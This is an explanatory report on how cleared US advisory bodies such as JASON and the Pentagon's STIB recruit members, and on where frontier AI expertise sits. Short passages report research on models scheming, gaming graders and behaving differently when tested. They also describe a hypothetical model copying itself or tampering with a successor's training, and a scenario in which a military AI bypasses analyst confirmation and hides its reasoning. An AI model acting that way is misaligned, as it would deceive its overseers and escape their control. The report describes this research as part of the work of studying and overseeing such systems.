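# Staffing a cleared national-security advisory body with frontier AI experts

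## What a cleared advisory body is and how a member is seated

A cleared advisory body is a group of outside experts who hold security clearances and advise a government on classified technical matters. Its members have other jobs and meet a few times a year to work on questions that an agency cannot put to the open scientific community. The best-known American examples are JASON, a self-selecting group of about 70 mostly academic scientists founded around 1960, and the Pentagon's Science, Technology and Innovation Board (STIB), established in 2026. Such bodies have trouble seating people with first-hand knowledge of frontier AI, the most capable current AI models, in large part because of the process for seating members.

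The work is usually narrow and technical. JASON's study topics include space architecture, non-traditional sensors, pulsed power and the aging of plutonium, according to HigherGov, a website that republishes federal procurement records. Agencies commission and pay for these studies one at a time. STIB covers a wider field, including manufacturing and Pentagon procurement, but it too works only on specific written tasks from senior officials. Both bodies therefore study AI questions only when an agency asks them to.

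### Clearances, need-to-know and sponsorship

Executive Order 13526, the basic US rule on classification, ranks information by the harm its release could do. Release of Secret information could do serious damage to national security, and release of Top Secret information could do exceptionally grave damage. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence material, largely about sources and methods, that agencies keep in separate compartments. TS/SCI means a Top Secret clearance with access to such compartments, which most intelligence material requires. A special access program (SAP) is a classified program, often for a weapon or a sensor, with limits on access beyond those of its clearance level.

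To see classified information, a person with a clearance must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know. Need-to-know means that someone responsible for the information has decided that the person requires it for a particular official task. For example, an adviser with TS/SCI who is studying satellite sensors is not entitled to see a file about AI and cyber operations.

Individuals cannot apply for a clearance themselves. A government agency, or a contractor already approved to handle classified work, must sponsor them, so a researcher who would like to advise first has to find a body that wants them as a member. The body's legal form determines who sponsors the member and which ethics rules apply.

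### Two legal forms

JASON's members work as consultants through the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. Under a contract with the Pentagon, MITRE handles the members' meetings, travel and security arrangements. Agencies order studies under the same contract.

The arrangement lasts only as long as someone renews the contract. According to Levinson's *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*, the Pentagon told MITRE in 2019 that it would not seek a new one. Congress then directed the Pentagon to continue using JASON. In the meantime, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear warheads, kept JASON working under its own $5 million contract. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* mentions three studies under that contract, including a classified study of aging in plutonium pits,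 the cores of warheads.

On May 21, 2026, the Pentagon's contracting office asked which organizations would be interested in managing JASON next, in a notice that HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* reproduces. According to the notice, the group has about 70 scholars, and its manager must host at least four meetings a year and provide classified facilities, communications and computing. Govly's summary of the notice, *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), adds that the manager must maintain an accredited secure facility and handle clearances up to TS/SCI and SAP, though not every member necessarily holds access at that level. Only university-affiliated research centers and federally funded research and development centers may compete, so a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable models) could not bid to run the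 group. The Pentagon's stated reason for the restriction is the need for unbiased research. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* describes these centers as having a long-term tie to a sponsoring agency, which should allow them to give independent and objective advice.

August 27, 2026, which the notice gave as the end of MITRE's contract, was the last date for placing new orders under it. The Pentagon had already moved that date once, from March 31. HigherGov (2026) records a separate order for MITRE to provide management support from March 1, 2026 to February 28, 2027, for up to $7.0 million, so JASON had a manager for six months after the August date. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since signed a successor contract. If it has not, new studies would be disrupted before the meetings, because agencies order each study separately.

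STIB takes the other form, a federal advisory committee whose members an official appoints. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved merging the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board to create it, according to the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) governs most US committees of outside advisers, including committees of this kind. It requires a charter, a balanced membership, and meetings and records that are open to the public unless an exemption applies.

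The Department of War's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board Charter* limits the board (STIB) to 40 members, who serve terms of one to four years with annual renewal. They receive travel costs but no pay. Members from outside the government become special government employees (SGEs), a category of temporary or part-time federal appointees, paid or unpaid, whom the government expects to use for no more than 130 days in any 365. Federal ethics law applies to SGEs in an adapted form. Some federal committees also seat "representative" members, who speak for a company or an interest group and do not become government employees. The Pentagon does not use them unless a statute or the president requires it to. An engineer from a frontier lab could therefore join STIB only as an individual who owes the government their own best judgment, and their finances would then fall under federal ethics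 law.

FACA's requirement that meetings be open has an exception for matters that must be kept secret. STIB met for three ten-hour days in May 2026 in Huntsville, Alabama, to consider the status of a missile test site in the Pacific. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) closed all three days to the public because the classified and unclassified material was too intertwined to discuss separately. The board's charter has no clause on clearances, so a member without one could have held a seat and still been unable to attend that meeting.

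A pending lawsuit concerns the line between the two forms. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on the future of warfare whose members include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril. Three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), sued in November. Their *Complaint* (2026) argues that the panel is an advisory committee because Pentagon leaders created and direct it and its members include outsiders, and that it lacks the charter, open records and balance FACA demands. The Pentagon responds that MITRE applies conflict-of-interest safeguards, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026). Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026) quotes Scott Amey of POGO, who objects that officials are presenting the panel as "some kind of contractor-like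 service", which in his view does not fit Hegseth's memo. CREW's *Watchdogs seek ruling to halt Pentagon panel stacked with defense industry insiders* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs have since asked the court to halt the panel before it delivers its findings on January 28, 2027.

JASON differs in at least one respect, since its members choose one another. Still, a ruling that a contractor's involvement does not exempt a panel from FACA would make it riskier to use the consultant form for a new group of AI advisers.

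### What frontier AI expertise consists of

Either form helps only if the body knows which experts it needs. "AI expert" is too loose a description, since it covers both a professor of computer vision and an engineer who tests unreleased models for deception. In its November 2025 report *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law & AI sorts the relevant people into eight categories. Those in foundational research and safety engineering develop methods for understanding and controlling models. This includes most of alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend and of detecting when they do not. People in model evaluation and red-teaming measure what a model can do and attack it to find its weaknesses. A third group studies what happens when several models interact, including whether they collude. Engineering and hardware specialists monitor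 running models and build the means to roll them back or shut them down. Specialists in adversarial defense protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and remove hidden backdoors. Those in application-layer security deal with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and with hostile instructions planted in the text a model reads. Data forensics specialists trace contaminated training data. People in the last category, systems safety and risk governance, check a model's security controls against published standards.

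The institute drew up this list for emergencies, when the government would need people to contain a failing system as well as explain it. A standing advisory body needs less hands-on engineering, but one of the institute's scenarios suggests that the holder of a single AI seat would still have to cover many fields. In it, a classified Pentagon system for spotting strategic threats begins to issue alerts based on unreliable data, bypasses the rule that two analysts must confirm each one, and obscures its reasoning when questioned. The institute lists six of the eight categories as necessary to work out what went wrong, and few people could cover all six. It adds that the people with the most current knowledge typically work at the technological frontier, most of them outside government.

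### From a name to a briefing

Under the membership plan attached to STIB's charter, the under secretary for research and engineering asks the board's staff and senior officials to suggest candidates. The official who runs the committee narrows the list, and the under secretary reviews it in consultation with the Pentagon's White House liaison. Lawyers and committee managers then check it against the rules. The secretary or deputy secretary makes the decision, and the candidate completes the ethics paperwork and training only after that. JASON's members choose new members themselves, but its consultants need the same clearances as STIB members to see the same classified information.

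For either body, the path from a proposal to a classified briefing has seven steps, and a candidate can drop out at any of them.

1. **Someone proposes the name.** People tend to suggest those they know, in fields they recognize. If the existing members and officials have few contacts among AI researchers, the right candidate never comes up.
2. **The candidate's employer agrees.** Much of the relevant expertise sits in private companies, which may not want to lend a senior researcher for several meetings a year, or may want a say in what the researcher does there.
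3. **The sponsor checks citizenship.** A foreign-born researcher who has become a US citizen can go forward. A non-citizen generally cannot, apart from a rare permission called a Limited Access Authorization, which covers specified material below Top Secret.
4. **The government investigates and decides on a clearance.** Officials judge the application against the 13 guidelines of a directive known as SEAD 4. Foreign contacts and past drug use can count against an applicant, and the wait alone can outlast a study.
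5. **Ethics officials or the contractor look at the candidate's finances.** Shares or options in a frontier lab are the obvious difficulty. For an SGE the main law is Section 208, which makes it a crime for federal employees to work on official matters that affect their own financial interests, unless they have a written waiver. A JASON consultant answers to the conflict rules in the contractor's agreement with the government.
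6. **Both sides say yes.** The candidate may decide that the seat costs too much in time, money or freedom to publish, or may object to the work. The government may turn down a qualified person for reasons of its own.
7. **The new member gets access to the particular secret.** This takes a signed nondisclosure agreement, a secure room and a need-to-know, and for a SAP the separate consent of those who control the program. A seated and cleared adviser can still find that the AI program in question is closed to them.

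In practice, the steps do not always follow this order. A researcher who dislikes military work will decline at the start, and STIB's candidates disclose their finances after the secretary has approved them. Someone who already holds a clearance can often skip most of step four, which gives an official in a hurry a reason to choose people who have advised the government before.

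## Who sits on the existing bodies: disciplines, age and renewal

Existing members decide whether to propose a frontier AI researcher for a seat at JASON, and Pentagon staff and officials decide at STIB. Neither body is publicly known to include a researcher who has trained or tested models at a frontier lab, though this is weak evidence about JASON, which has no official public roster.

### How JASON renews itself

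JASON's first members were all prominent physicists and friends of its founders. In the late 1950s, many academic physicists spent their summers consulting for the Pentagon through defense contractors, who made twice as much from the work as the physicists did. A few of the physicists, based at Berkeley, planned a company to sell their time directly. According to Palladium's essay *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington*, the physicist Charles Townes persuaded them to work inside the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit, instead. The founders then invited the people they most wanted to work with to Washington, and about 80 percent joined. Seven of the first members, roughly a third, went on to win Nobel Prizes.

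The group has picked its own members ever since. No known rule requires them to pick physicists, but their selection process favors people like themselves. A member suggests someone whose work they know, often someone from their own field or department. The others decide whether the candidate's research is distinguished enough, which they can judge best in subjects they work on. The candidate must also be free for much of the summer and able to get a clearance. Those selected may stay for many years, and will in time suggest candidates from among their own acquaintances.

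JASON's summer requirement favors university professors. In 2002 the group met in La Jolla, California, from mid-June to early August. Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) describes its members at the time, about 50 people, as all tenured professors at major research universities. A professor with no summer teaching can usually attend without asking for leave, which an engineer at an AI company would have to do. Tenure also sets a rough lower limit on age, since few scientists get it before their thirties.

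JASON would change slowly even if its members decided tomorrow to recruit AI researchers. Suppose a group of 70 replaces four members a year, and one of the four newcomers is an AI researcher. (Both figures are invented, since JASON does not publish its turnover.) After five years the group would have five AI researchers, or 7 percent of its members. If every open seat went to an AI researcher for five years, it would have 20, still under 30 percent, and it would have recruited no biologists or space engineers in that time.

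The founders' network did let in some unusual people, and early sponsors were willing to overlook radical political statements by some members. Freeman Dyson, one of the best-known early members, never earned a doctorate. Nicholas Christofilos was an engineer who worked for an elevator maintenance business in Greece and designed particle accelerators in his spare time. American physicists ignored his letters at first, then found that some of his ideas had anticipated recent advances, and an American laboratory hired him. So a lack of formal credentials did not rule a person out if the physicists could recognize the quality of the work. A gifted engineer from a frontier lab would need members who could judge AI work.

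### What is known of JASON's disciplines and ages

JASON's mix of disciplines has changed since its founding, mostly in response to outside events. According to Palladium, the group had added only a few members by the time its work on the Vietnam War made it a target for protesters. Many members then quietly left, so JASON had to look for replacements beyond the founders' circle and began to take people who were not physicists. After the Cold War, biology and information technology became more important, and in the mid-1990s JASON started to study biotechnology, including ways to detect biological weapons.

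If AI follows the same pattern, agencies could influence JASON's membership without choosing anyone, by paying for more AI studies. Members who were repeatedly asked about model training would have a reason to find colleagues who could answer, although the earlier shift took decades.

By 2002 JASON included biologists, chemists, computer scientists and engineers, according to Roy Schwitters, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin and a member since 1995, who is quoted in Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002). The article gives no numbers for each field, and HigherGov's copy of the 2026 contract notice does not break down the current membership by discipline or age.

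There is even less evidence about the age of JASON's members. Members have joked that the name stands for "Junior Achiever, Somewhat Older Now", and the Palladium essay contrasts this with the young prodigies of the early years. The joke is weak evidence, though long service and a preference for tenured professors would both raise the average age. Today's JASON may well consist mostly of older physicists, but that claim rests on the group's history and a few remarks by members, and nobody has published the figures needed to check it.

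### The 2002 dispute with DARPA

One sponsor did try to choose members for JASON. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, had paid for much of JASON's work for 42 years. In late 2001 the agency, under its director Tony Tether, insisted that JASON admit three people, whom Physics Today identifies only as two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON's members decided that the three did not meet the group's standards and refused to admit them. DARPA then canceled its $1.5 million contract.

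A DARPA spokesperson said that the group was too heavily oriented toward physics and could not adjust its priorities to a post-Cold War world, but did not mention computing. Two of the three nominees came from Silicon Valley, so Tether may have wanted people who knew the technology industry, but DARPA declined to discuss the membership dispute.

Schwitters called the complaint "nonsense" and pointed to the chemists, biologists and computer scientists JASON had already admitted. He added that "the standards are high and people have to be distinguished in their research." Several members believed that DARPA really wanted some control over the group's agenda. Representative Rush Holt of New Jersey asked two House leaders for money to reinstate JASON, arguing that letting DARPA select members would compromise the objectivity of the group's advice. Because DARPA kept quiet, the published account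 comes mainly from JASON and its supporters.

JASON won its dispute with DARPA and kept the right to choose its members. On May 10, 2002, it signed a $3.3 million contract with another Pentagon office, which oversees the department's whole science and technology program. It had about 15 studies to work on, Physics Today reported, and about half of its work was classified. DARPA could withdraw its money but couldn't place anyone in the group, so an official who wants AI researchers in JASON today would probably have to persuade the existing members.

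The coverage never named the three, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were weak candidates or good ones of an unfamiliar kind. Palladium describes their academic credentials as "underwhelming", and JASON judged them by the same standard. That standard is a problem for AI. A lab scientist with a strong publication record could meet it, but an engineer who knows how to keep a long training run stable, or how to stop someone from stealing a model's weights, may have published almost nothing, because employers often keep such work secret. JASON's members may judge candidates differently now, but they have not said so publicly.

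### Who worked on the 2017 AI study

The Pentagon's research and engineering office commissioned JASON's 2016 study of AI, which resulted in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The office asked JASON to explain recent advances to technically trained readers from outside computer science, assess how those advances might bear on artificial general intelligence (machines that could do any task a human can), and recommend basic research for the Pentagon to support.

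The author field on the report's documentation page is blank and the appendices list only outside speakers, so it is not known which members did the work or whether any of them was a computer scientist.

Seventeen outside speakers are on record as having briefed the group on June 27, June 28 and July 6, 2016. Nine came from universities, among them Stuart Russell and Jitendra Malik of Berkeley, Honglak Lee of the University of Michigan, and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who was then president of the field's main professional association. Seven were officials, two of them from the office that paid for the study and the others from DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the research arms of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Peter Norvig of Google was the only speaker from a company, and nobody came from OpenAI, which was then about six months old.

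JASON thanks David Han, an official in the sponsoring office, for arranging the briefings, so the choice of speakers probably reflected the Pentagon's contacts as well as JASON's own. All the briefings were unclassified. Outside experts can thus brief the group without being members, though they do not help write its conclusions.

The study found that, increasingly, only large organizations with big labeled datasets and many specialized chips could do cutting-edge AI research. One of the 17 speakers came from such an organization. Universities still did much of the leading work in 2016, so this mix of speakers was less odd then than it would be now.

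Without a public roster, outsiders cannot tell whether JASON has since recruited researchers who work on large language models. Much of the group's work is classified, so a later AI study might not be public either.

### The 33 members of STIB

STIB's membership is much easier to examine because the Department of War published all the members' names with their ranks and degrees. In May 2026 Hegseth approved a second round of appointments, which brought the board to 33 members. Eight are retired military officers, and 15 are listed with a doctorate.

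The table sorts 16 of the 33 members by the kind of work they have done for most of their careers. It is based on the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's official member biographies, such as *Shaun Maguire* (2026), except for James Gosler's entry, which is based on a press release from his employer, Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that does defense research. Some placements are debatable because several members have moved between government, contractors and business.

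| Main career | Member | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Defense research, engineering and testing | Milan Nikolich (chair) | Former Pentagon director for research and technology |
| | Steven Walker | Former director of DARPA, then technology chief at Lockheed Martin |
| | Brad Tousley | Former president of Raytheon BBN, now at a space company |
| | John Betz | Electrical engineer who joined MITRE after two defense firms |
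| | James Gosler | Senior fellow at Johns Hopkins APL |
| | Dan Javorsek | Former commander of an Air Force unit that tests aircraft |
| | John Robusto | Director for strategic programs at Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory |
| | Bryant Wysocki | Retired officer and former Air Force adviser, now head of a research firm |
| Technology investment | Shaun Maguire | Partner at Sequoia Capital |
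| | John Hering | Founder of the companies Lookout and Coalition, and investor |
| | Alexander Jacobson | Founder of the investment firm 137 Ventures |
| Physics at nuclear weapons laboratories | Michael Anastasio | Former director of both Livermore and Los Alamos |
| | James Trebes | Physicist at Livermore from 1984 to 2023 |
| University engineering | Victoria Coleman | Professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley |
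| Biology and health technology | Alicia Jackson | Director of the federal health research agency ARPA-H |
| Intelligence | Alec Bierbauer | Former CIA case officer |

None of the 16 made a career of training, testing or aligning frontier models, though some have worked close to AI. Nikolich led the Pentagon's efforts in machine learning, directed energy, microelectronics, quantum science and biotechnology. Maguire led Sequoia's investments in the frontier lab xAI and in SpaceX, and Hering has also backed AI companies. An investor of this kind may know a lab's plans and senior people very well without ever having worked out why a model failed a safety test.

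The remaining 17 include four more retired officers and four people with the title "The Honorable", which is used in Washington for those who have held high office. Christopher Miller, a former acting defense secretary, is one of the four with that title. Ranks and titles alone are not enough to rule out a frontier researcher among the 17.

The biographies do not give ages, but some of the careers are very long. Betz earned his first degree in 1976. Gosler has spent more than five decades in national security technology, and Tousley has spent more than 42 years in government, industry and the military. Trebes worked at Livermore for 39 years. People with this much experience know how the Pentagon buys and tests weapons and have seen many programs fail, but they finished their training long before large language models existed.

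The Science, Technology and Innovation Board's early work helps explain its makeup. Under the membership plan, the Pentagon weighs candidates' backgrounds against the subjects it expects to assign. The first assignments concerned the Pacific missile test site at Kwajalein Atoll and the way the department develops and secures software. An expert in missile testing was more obviously useful for these than an alignment researcher. The board also lists the use of generative AI among recent study topics, though its two predecessors evidently took up those topics. If the Pentagon assigned more work of that kind, the secretary could change the membership to suit it under the plan.

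The secretary could also do it quickly. The board's home page shows 18 members, apparently the first round, so the second round added 15 at once. In May 2026 seven of the 40 permitted seats were still empty. The Department of War also limits members to two consecutive terms unless the secretary or deputy secretary approves more, so a member would normally leave after eight years at most. Slow turnover is therefore much less of an obstacle at STIB than at JASON. It matters more whether the staff and officials who suggest names know any frontier AI researchers.

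### Executives on the White House's council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advises the White House, is closer to the AI industry, and in 2026 it is full of technology executives. They know what their companies intend to build and can ask their staff for the details, but people who run large companies rarely test the models themselves. Such a council also has a strong commercial interest in the advice it gives. PCAST shows that a government can recruit from the industry without getting the researchers whose knowledge it lacks.

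In October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. It is unclear whether the task force will include technical members from outside the government.

### The case for physicists and veterans

There are good reasons to keep the current members of these bodies. Physicists can work on a wide range of quantitative problems. In JASON's first years, its members studied how to spot missiles by their infrared signature, how to tell warheads from decoys with methods borrowed from astronomy, and how to detect nuclear explosions underground and in the atmosphere. Physicists can also follow the basic mathematics of AI. An appendix to JASON's 2017 study derives the standard method of training a neural network for readers who know some multivariable calculus and linear algebra.

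Long-serving members also tend to have clearances already and to know one another. Schwitters told Physics Today that members work together on a problem for weeks, unlike a review committee. An essay in Palladium goes further, arguing that JASON worked because its founders belonged to a small community with strict standards, and that it became less cohesive and less elite as it took in other disciplines. This would be a reason to add AI researchers slowly. But the essay also blames the decline on the Vietnam protests and the loss of political patrons, and it gives no way to separate those causes from the change in disciplines.

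Such a community is hard to build from nothing. Britain tried for years to set up its own version of JASON, with help from the American group's leaders, and gave up because too few British physicists wanted to take part.

The argument for independence has the most historical support. JASON concluded in several studies that the bombing of North Vietnam was futile, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara copied lines from one of its reports into a memo to President Johnson. In 1989 the group reviewed Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for satellites that would ram enemy missiles, and Pentagon officials announced that JASON had endorsed it. JASON's chairman and other members then told journalists that the Pentagon was overstating their support, which enraged missile defense officials. A tenured professor can contradict officials publicly without risking their job. An employee of a frontier lab might be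 just as frank about missiles, but on AI they would be advising on their own employer's business.

JASON's independence has limits. Universities pay its members' salaries, but its studies depend on agencies that can stop funding them, as DARPA did. Palladium argues that after 2002 the group had to find and meet demand to survive, much like a consulting firm.

The main argument against relying on the present members is that they lack recent, first-hand knowledge of frontier models. A physicist can learn from published papers how a model is trained, but papers are much less help in learning how an unreleased model behaves under testing or which safeguards a lab tried and then dropped. People learn these things by working on the models, and the details go out of date within months. A computer science professor without access to a frontier lab's models has much the same problem, so replacing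 physicists with academic computer scientists would only partly solve it.

This gap in knowledge also weakens the argument from independence. JASON's members could contradict the Pentagon on missile defense because they could do the calculations themselves. On frontier AI they would have to take more on trust from briefers, some of whom would work for the companies whose claims the group was meant to check. A few members with recent experience inside a lab could tell the others which claims to doubt and what evidence to ask for.

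## Where people with frontier AI expertise work

Most people with recent, first-hand experience of frontier models work for the few companies that build them. Alignment research is more spread out. By the most detailed public count, frontier labs employed about 15 percent of the people doing technical AI safety research full time in 2025. The rest worked at universities, nonprofits, startups and government institutes, where researchers mostly study models that labs have already released or small ones they train themselves. An advisory body could therefore find an alignment researcher outside the labs, but it would have much more trouble finding one there who knew the labs' newest models.

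### How many alignment researchers there are

The count comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online post that lists 70 organizations working on technical AI safety, a field made up largely of alignment research. Three of them had closed by 2025, and the other 67 had the equivalent of 604 full-time staff. Grouping the post's entries by employer gives these totals:

| Employer | Full-time equivalents | Largest entries |
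|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 90 | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5 |
| Universities | 131 | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, a Cambridge group 15 |
| Government bodies | 51 | UK AI Security Institute 50 |
| Nonprofits, startups and independent researchers | 332 | METR 31, Apart Research 30, Goodfire 29 |

The post's estimates are what its author calls "an intuitive guess", based on each organization's staff page, LinkedIn and research output. Two readers thought the lab figures looked low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. The author agreed that the figures might be too low, partly because they leave out lab staff who work on safety only some of the time. Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years rose with each revision, and suggested that the current total might be too low by a third or a half.

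Some of the 604 people counted would be of little use to a US advisory body. The count is worldwide, so it includes people at the British government's institute and in a group at Peking University. It also includes 78 people at organizations such as MATS and Constellation, which mainly train researchers or give them somewhere to work.

Olson (2026) roughly estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had about 373 people working full time on safety, or 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The estimate appeared in a March 2026 Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, and the figures here come from Mentat's summary of it, *Safety's rounding error*.

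Olson's figure for OpenAI is 13 times the one in the 2025 post. A few months of hiring could hardly explain that, so the two counts must define safety work very differently. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define "safety", and that alignment research, red-teaming, policy and trust-and-safety work (keeping abusive users and content off a service) are different jobs. Putting Olson's total into the 2025 count would raise the labs' share from 15 percent to about 42 percent, but that overstates the share because it applies a broad definition to the labs and a narrow one to everyone else. The true share of alignment researchers who work at labs is probably between 15 and 42 percent.

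Neither count covers the people who train frontier models or secure their weights, and nobody has published a count of them. An advisory body would want some of these people too. Those who train the models must nearly all work at frontier labs, since only those labs train frontier models.

### The report on AI talent for emergencies

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that the overwhelming majority of AI technical expertise lies outside the federal government, with the highest concentration in private companies. According to the report, frontier labs alone employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security. The report is the broadest survey of where these experts work. It draws on interviews with current and former US officials who had worked on AI policy and national security, consultations with experts outside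 government, and public sources.

The interviews are better evidence of where experts work than of how many there are. The institute looked only at US citizens because it was interested in people who could get a clearance. Interviewees said that the government has no complete list of cleared AI security specialists, and that agencies often cannot see what skills other agencies have. Companies were reluctant to describe their staff because doing so can reveal what they plan to build. For these reasons, the institute calls any map of outside experts a best guess.

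Its main finding is still hard to dispute. ARI, an AI policy group, reached a similar view of the Pentagon in *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, which cites repeated reviews that found the department had too few AI specialists and could not identify the ones it had. The White House ordered a reserve of non-governmental AI experts in NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 on AI in national security agencies. ARI reads this as an implicit admission that the government cannot permanently hire everyone it would need in a crisis.

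### What people inside a lab know

Published research covers much of what an adviser would need to know about alignment in general. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists several studies that Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, has published with OpenAI. One tested training methods meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly working against their developers' intentions. Another examined how models' behavior changes when they know they are being tested. A third found that, as training by trial and reward continues, models can increasingly favor what a grader would score highly over what the user asked for.

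A professor who has read these papers knows that a good test result may be misleading, but not how misleading it is for the model a lab is using this month. Labs run their strongest models internally before releasing them, often for a long time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise in this period. For example, a model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training.

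Lab employees also know how the company handles its models. They can find out whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. They hear about incidents that happen during development, while outside testers have usually seen only the final version shortly before release. Apollo Research cites a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and believes no test of a final version could have caught it.

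Failed experiments are probably the hardest thing to learn about from outside a lab. Labs have little reason to write up a safeguard that did not work, and a detailed account might help an attacker. But an official considering that safeguard for a military system would want to know that a lab had tried it and given up.

Labs have reasons to keep some safety information private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

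Two assessments by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, suggest that the importance of private information depends on the question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, so an outsider could follow most of the argument.

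In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it wanted to remove information that could help its competitors move faster. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they removed.

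*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what public readers missed in an August 2026 Anthropic report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall effect might plausibly exceed two. The public statement was accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was.

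Knowledge held inside AI companies sometimes becomes public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's decision in November to release data on how well its successive models predict text. Outsiders can now study those data without joining the company, though OpenAI chose what to publish and when.

### Experts outside the labs

An advisory body needs only a few AI members. STIB had seven empty seats in May 2026, so even a pool of 50 people would be enough to fill them if some had the right knowledge and could serve.

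**Universities.** The 2025 post counts 131 full-time equivalents in university groups, or about 106 without the groups at Cambridge and Peking. The count leaves out most professors who work on machine learning more generally, so it surely understates the number of academics with relevant skills. University researchers tend to know the theory well and have summers free, and many own no shares in a lab. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that the labs are drawing professors and students away from universities. If that is right, this source of independent advice is shrinking.

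**Evaluators and other nonprofits.** In 2025, METR had about 31 people, Apollo Research had 19, Transluce had 15 and Redwood Research had 10. Transluce studies how to oversee AI systems, and Redwood works on keeping control of models that may be misaligned. Staff at these four organizations work on the questions an advisory body would probably ask, and some of them have used unreleased models.

**National laboratories.** There is no public count of AI safety staff at the Energy Department's laboratories, and the 2025 post does not list any of the laboratories. One official told the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that the laboratories have more AI expertise than people realize, though they too find it hard to recruit. They have some of the world's largest supercomputers, and OpenAI has given them access to some of its models. But using an AI company's finished model, even on a classified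 network, teaches a scientist fairly little about how the company trained it.

**Federally funded research centers.** MITRE, the RAND Corporation and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory work on AI security, and many of their staff already hold clearances. The institute considers them the easiest outside experts for the government to call on. The 2025 post, the best-known count of safety researchers, also omits them, although they could join a classified study soonest. RAND studies how to protect model weights, and MITRE runs AI red-teaming, but neither builds frontier models.

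**The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)**, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tests AI models for the US government. It had just over 20 staff when the institute wrote its report, including specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity. One interviewee considered it the government's leading group for assessing AI. Its staff could brief an advisory body, but recruiting several of them would take a large share of the office away from its own work. The National Security Agency also has an AI security center, whose size is not public.

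**Former lab employees** have the right experience, but nobody has counted them. Some leave because they disagree with their employer. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon announced a resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction. Someone who resigns that publicly may be willing to advise a government, or may not want to work with its military at all.

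Many senior people who leave a lab soon join or start another AI company. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, runs Safe Superintelligence, and its former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, runs Thinking Machines Lab. The forecasting company FutureSearch could confirm between five and nine people at Thinking Machines who had held senior posts at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Even those who leave the industry may still own shares in their old lab.

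### Evaluators with access to Anthropic and OpenAI

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI began to let some outside evaluators work inside their companies. Until then, evaluators had mostly worked remotely, under terms the lab set. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it accessed the model over the internet under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the results before publication.

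Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar pledge. On October 15 Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work with this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six people equipment, office space and access to its internal tools, and kept the right to have certain sensitive findings redacted.

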